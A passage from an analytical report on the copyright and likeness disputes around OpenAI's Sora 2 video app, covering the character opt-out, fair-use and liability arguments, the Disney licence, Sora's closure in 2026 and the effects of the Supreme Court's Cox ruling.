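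Part of the agencies' charge is clearly true, because OpenAI chose the opt-out deliberately. Altman wrote in his post that the company had spent a lot of time discussing the issue before the launch, and Shetty had publicly defended the default. After the Ghibli images and three lawsuits by studios against other AI companies, OpenAI must have known that some owners would object.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI wanted the outcry or planned the reversal in advance. The agencies can point to its contradictory briefings and the publicity it gained, but a rushed launch would have produced much the same evidence. OpenAI offers only its executives' word. Its general counsel, Che Chang, denied a press stunt and told Bloomberg Law that the company had believed Sora would be good but had not known it would be a hit. Internal messages from September 2025 could settle the question, but nobody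 outside the company seems to have seen any.

### Would an opt-out stand up in court?

Suppose a user asks Sora for police body-camera footage of SpongeBob speeding away from a traffic stop, a popular format in the app's first week. The user posts the result to the feed. Paramount, which owns the character, has never contacted OpenAI.

Someone has probably infringed Paramount's copyright, unless a defence applies. Mark Lemley of Stanford said in CNBC's *Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the cartoon videos were "going to infringe copyright". Powerful models tend to memorise some of their training material, and characters are especially exposed because copyright protects them in the abstract. Matthew Sag, who teaches copyright and AI law at Emory University, calls this the "Snoopy problem". Discussing OpenAI's later licence from Disney in Roytburg's *OpenAI and Disney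 just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (2025), Sag considered the case for training on unlicensed works "very strong", but said a fair use defence starts to "crumble" once memorised material reaches the outputs.

OpenAI's best argument is that the user made the copy, because the user chose SpongeBob and the software responded automatically. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument from the cable company Cablevision, holding that customers who recorded programmes on its remote servers made those copies themselves. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, agreed with a reader who said that Sora was a tool and that its users were the infringers, though he still expected lawsuits over training.

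But a Cablevision customer picked an existing programme and received that programme, whereas a Sora user supplies a sentence and OpenAI's model generates the drawing, movement and voice. A court could reasonably find that OpenAI made the copy, or at least made it with the user. OpenAI also displays the copy in its own feed, regardless of who made it.

If the user alone is the direct infringer, OpenAI could still face secondary liability. Paramount's better claim would be vicarious liability, since OpenAI could have refused the prompt, as it refused many others. OpenAI might reply that it was not yet making money from Sora, but courts can treat infringing material that attracts customers as a financial benefit. Contributory liability would be harder to prove after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, and the many Sora videos that contain no copyrighted characters help OpenAI's defense.

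Parody would protect some clips. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court distinguished between parody, which comments on the work it borrows from, and humour that uses a famous work to make some other point. A video that mocks SpongeBob's relentless cheerfulness might qualify, while a video of a traffic stop that is funny mainly because SpongeBob is driving has a weaker claim. OpenAI could also argue that a ten-second joke doesn't replace an episode. But courts can count lost licence fees as market harm too, and Altman's offer to share revenue suggests that owners could sell such licences.

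Guadamuz thought OpenAI might be relying on the legal protection of notice and takedown, which would explain the opt-out. A service can lose this protection if it knows about a particular infringement and leaves it up, but general awareness that users infringe is not usually enough, so OpenAI's advance warning to the studios might not remove the protection. The greater difficulty is that the procedure focuses on users' uploads. A clip in the feed may count as an upload, but its generation by OpenAI's own model hardly does. Guadamuz noted that nobody had tested the theory in this setting.

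Paramount's silence makes little difference to whether anyone infringed. Jason Bloom, a copyright litigator, said in Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI's Copyright Gamble* (2025) that under copyright law a company cannot simply announce that it will use everybody's works unless the owners object.

The best precedent for OpenAI is probably *Field v. Google* (2006). A federal court in Nevada found that Field, a writer, had given Google implied permission to keep copies of his web pages, because he knew that a simple tag would prevent it and chose not to use one. But Field had put those pages on the open web, and the tag was a well-known standard that Google's software followed automatically. OpenAI gave the owners of characters no comparable tool. In 2011 a federal judge in New York rejected a settlement over Google's book-scanning project, in part because it would have bound authors who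 did not opt out.

Whether an owner has objected could affect the damages, because American law allows higher damages for wilful infringement, and a company that keeps generating a character after the owner complains looks more like a wilful infringer. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to honour objections, but the lack of an objection does not give it a right to generate the character. Sag thought AI companies' only realistic choices were to filter prompts and outputs aggressively or to strike deals with the owners.

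### The joint statement on likeness

Performers soon got a clearer answer than the owners of characters did. On 20 October, SAG-AFTRA (2025) issued a joint statement with OpenAI, Bryan Cranston, CAA, UTA and the Association of Talent Agents. When Sora 2 came out, users had been able to generate Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its guardrails.

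The statement said that OpenAI's policy had required an opt-in for voice and likeness from the start. CAA and UTA both signed it, which further supports OpenAI's account of the rule. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Cranston thanked the company for its policy and for improving the guardrails, and that Astin welcomed a positive resolution of "this particular case".

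Neither the MPA nor any studio was a party to the statement, which dealt with performers, not characters. At most, it might help Tom Kenny, the actor who voices SpongeBob. Paramount still had no public commitment from OpenAI about the character itself beyond Altman's post.

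## What became of the promise

OpenAI tightened Sora's output filter to block characters on 3 October, the day of Altman's post, and within a week users were complaining that the app refused too many requests. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, apparently without giving rightsholders the detailed controls or share of revenue that some wanted.

### The output filter

Eight days after the launch, a reporter asked Sora for a video of Dracula hanging out in Paris. The app blocked the request, citing "similarity to third-party content", according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. It also blocked requests for Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse. All three characters are in the public domain in the United States, so anyone may use them there without permission.

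Disney still owns its later versions of Mickey and Pooh, and OpenAI could not be sure which version the model would draw, so it had a reason to refuse both characters. The refusal of Dracula is more surprising, because nobody owns Bram Stoker's 1897 novel or could have opted out on its behalf, although a film studio might have objected over its own version of the count. So by the second week, OpenAI was probably blocking characters that its filter recognised, whether or not an owner had complained.

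These refusals also support OpenAI's earlier warning to the British government that strict filters would block lawful uses. Some users said they could hardly generate anything without getting a violation notice. Others posted protest videos, including one described by TheWrap in which an AI-generated Martin Luther King Jr. called for an end to the blocks.

The filter still missed protected material. TheWrap's reporter soon obtained a video with Godzilla dancing in the background and another with TIE Fighters from *Star Wars* in pursuit. Altman had warned that some videos would get through, and Jackson notes that this was true even when the owner had opted out. People could also evade the filter deliberately. OpenAI does not seem to have published error rates for characters, so it is unclear whether the filter improved over the following months.

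### Controls and payment

The granular control that Altman described would have let rights holders limit how their characters were used, as well as block them entirely. Paramount, for example, could have allowed SpongeBob in comedies but kept him out of a Nazi uniform. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said that official cameos for fictional characters were "on the roadmap", according to *Fictional characters are (officially) coming to Sora as OpenAI manages copyright chaos*. People could already set conditions on their own cameos, so OpenAI had a working system to build on.

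OpenAI does not appear to have released such a tool to rightsholders, and none seems to have reported receiving a share of revenue. OpenAI could have made private arrangements, but Altman's offer was open to any rightsholder who wanted users to generate their characters, and a scheme that broad would have needed public terms.

There was also little money to share. At launch, OpenAI had said only that it might eventually charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Jackson quotes Altman's hope that fan engagement would be "even more valuable than the revenue share". That might be true for a company that sells toys and cinema tickets, but an independent animator would probably have needed the payment.

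### CODA's request

On 27 October 2025, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), a Japanese trade body that fights piracy, sent OpenAI a written request about Sora 2. CODA's 36 corporate members included Studio Ghibli, Toei and Square Enix, according to GMA Network.

CODA (2025) asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission and to respond "sincerely" when members complained about infringing outputs. CODA said, without giving figures, that a large portion of Sora's output closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI had trained on them.

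CODA rejected the opt-out because Japanese law generally requires permission before anyone uses a work. It said that nothing in that law lets a company avoid liability by responding to objections afterwards. Jason Bloom had made much the same argument about American law.

Japanese law is less helpful to CODA on training. Since 2019 it has allowed people to copy works for data analysis, including AI training, unless they also mean to enjoy the works' expression or would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. This may be why CODA made a narrower claim about training, saying that the copying "may" infringe when a system later reproduces particular works in its outputs.

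CODA took its description of the opt-out from media reports. By late October, Altman had already promised to replace that policy, but his promise covered only outputs, so it did not meet CODA's first request, which was about training. GMA Network did not make this distinction when it described the opt-out as a way to exclude works from training.

Eighteen Japanese companies, including Kodansha, Kadokawa and Square Enix, criticised both the training and the opt-out in a joint statement, as Mateo reported for Anime News Network.

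### The Disney licence

In the autumn, Disney had told OpenAI to keep all Disney works out of Sora. In December 2025 the two companies announced a three-year licence that would let Sora's users generate more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. They included Mickey Mouse, Simba, Iron Man and Darth Vader, and the licence also covered costumes, vehicles and settings. ChatGPT's image generator would be able to produce the same characters, and Disney+ would show a selection of the Sora videos. The companies expected to start in early 2026, but they still had to negotiate the final agreements and get their boards' approval.

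The licence excluded the likenesses and voices of actors. Disney offered "animated, masked and creature characters" and listed Han Solo only in an animated or illustrated version. A user could therefore put Han Solo in a video without using Harrison Ford's face. This avoided the conflict that had arisen over Bryan Cranston's role in *Breaking Bad*.

Disney also barred users from showing its characters with sex, drugs or alcohol, or having them interact with other companies' characters, according to a New York Times report cited in *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*. Altman had promised controls of this sort in October. The ban on mixing characters also meant that OpenAI did not have to divide payments between several owners.

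The licence barred OpenAI from training on Disney's content, according to WDEF's *Disney Signs $1 Billion OpenAI Deal, Licenses 200+ Characters To Sora Platform*. Disney's announcement did not mention training. Such a bar would presumably apply only to future training and would not remove what Sora's model had already learned from *The Simpsons* or *Star Wars*.

The money would mostly have flowed from Disney to OpenAI. Disney planned to invest $1 billion in the company and buy its technology for staff and new products. In return, it would receive shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Disney had bought the shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the deal as entirely in stock warrants, with no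 cash licensing fee. These accounts may describe different parts of the deal, with the shares as Disney's investment and the warrants as its payment for the characters.

Disney's return on its investment in OpenAI would have depended on the company's value, not on how often people generated Mickey Mouse, so it was not the revenue sharing that Altman had offered to rightsholders in general. Disney could negotiate its own terms because it had famous characters and a billion dollars to invest. Few other owners could have done the same, and no other major owner seems to have announced that it was opting in.

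### The closing of Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The website and app shut down on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The API, which let other companies build Sora into their own products, was due to end on 24 September. OpenAI said it would eventually delete users' data, but it could not recall the clips people had posted elsewhere.

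Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to focus its staff and computing power on fewer products. Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI developers were short of it. The research team would keep working on simulating the physical world to advance robotics.

The Disney deal ended with the app. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands, so the share purchase the Journal had reported cannot have gone through. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* adds that the companies never finalised the agreement and that the news reportedly blindsided Disney. Disney thanked OpenAI for a "constructive collaboration" and said it would continue to work with AI platforms.

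It is unclear whether the copyright rules caused Sora's failure. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says that the guardrails "killed some of the interest in the app", but it was discussing the limits on celebrities' likenesses. Axios cites a TechCrunch report that downloads had fallen 45% by January. People may have left because they could no longer make SpongeBob videos, but new apps also often lose their novelty within a few months, and download figures cannot separate the two causes.

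Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reports that observers blamed unresolved copyright concerns, computing costs and the difficulty of making money from video for the shutdown. Cost seems the better explanation. OpenAI gave up Sora three months after Disney agreed to supply some of the world's most popular characters. If a lack of permission had been the main problem, that agreement would have made OpenAI less likely to give up Sora.

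### The Seedance letter and the missing lawsuit

In February 2026 the MPA sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI firm. The letter, a formal demand that often precedes a lawsuit, went to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, over its video generator Seedance 2.0. The previous October, the MPA had only issued a public statement about Sora 2. It may have been gentler with OpenAI because Altman had already promised changes.

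No rightsholder seems to have sued OpenAI over characters in Sora 2, though copyright suits against AI developers were common. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) recorded 138 by 29 August, including Disney's cases against Midjourney and MiniMax.

Three other suits against OpenAI involved Sora or video but not a studio's characters. In April 2026 several YouTube creators accused the company of scraping their videos for training, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment v OpenAI Inc*. The digital library company OverDrive sued over the name Sora, which it already used for a reading app. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February a judge barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" in Sora while the video service Cameo pursued a trademark claim.

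The studios had reasons not to sue even if they thought the opt-out was unlawful. OpenAI began blocking characters within days, Disney was soon negotiating a licence, and the app's closure removed the need for a court order to stop it. Copyright owners can still seek damages. American law generally allows three years to bring a claim, which for videos from Sora's first week means until autumn 2028.

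### The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox*

Any studio that sued would have to deal with *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed contributory liability. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers pirated music. The Court reversed the verdict, even though Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers.

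The Court held that contributory liability requires intent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the defendant actively induced infringement or provided a service with no substantial non-infringing uses. Showing that the defendant knew its customers were infringing is not enough. Justice Sotomayor noted in a concurrence that the decision did not draw a bright line around every technology platform.

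Two early rulings in lower courts suggest where the limits may lie. In one, a photographer who had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices said the company did nothing. The judge let the case proceed, partly because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. In the other, authors accused the chip company NVIDIA of giving customers scripts built to download a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its wider software had many legitimate uses, but the authors had targeted only the scripts, and the judge let their claim proceed too. Both judges had to assume the allegations were true, so neither decided who was right.

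Sora does not fit easily into either of the Supreme Court's categories. It had many lawful uses, and a studio would need evidence that OpenAI had encouraged people to infringe, not just allowed them to. The Twitter ruling suggests that OpenAI's copyright complaint form could have helped its defence if the company acted on owners' reports. In that limited respect, *Cox* makes an opt-out safer for a developer, but it does not help a company that made the infringing copy itself.

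Even after *Cox*, a federal judge in California refused on 22 May 2026 to dismiss the studios' claims against MiniMax over its Hailuo video generator. The judge found it plausible that Hailuo's near-perfect versions of the studios' characters amounted to both direct and secondary infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

### Midjourney and the training cases

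Midjourney, which Disney and Universal had sued in June 2025, tried to use *Cox* to narrow the case. In July 2026 it asked the judge to reject the contributory infringement claim without a trial. It argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that it actively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) described this as following "OpenAI's successful strategy", which suggests that OpenAI had already used the ruling to defeat a similar claim.

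The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they argued a plaintiff may still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement. Midjourney answered that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties. Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If he rules for Midjourney, the company would still face the claim that it copied the characters itself.

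The studios have meanwhile gained access to Midjourney's training data. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that Midjourney has left nothing out. The studios can then search the data for their own films. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have had similar access to Sora's training data.

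OpenAI's main copyright case is in New York, where authors, newspapers and others are suing over its use of their text. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. A ruling for OpenAI would strengthen its argument that it could train Sora on films, but would not settle whether Sora's outputs infringed copyright.

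### Characters in ChatGPT images

Altman had also said that OpenAI would try out its approach in Sora and then apply it consistently across its products. After OpenAI began restricting Sora, people could still use ChatGPT to recreate famous cartoon characters with almost no effort, according to Futurism's *Cartoonishly Evil*.

OpenAI has since released newer image generators. *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes layers of filtering much like those of the March 2025 generator. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety documentation for a later version, describes similar safeguards and warns that greater realism could make deepfakes of real people more convincing.

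As of December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have stated publicly whether ChatGPT blocks copyrighted characters by default or only after an owner objects. The Disney licence would have settled the question for more than 200 characters, since it covered still images as well as video, but it ended before the companies finalised it.
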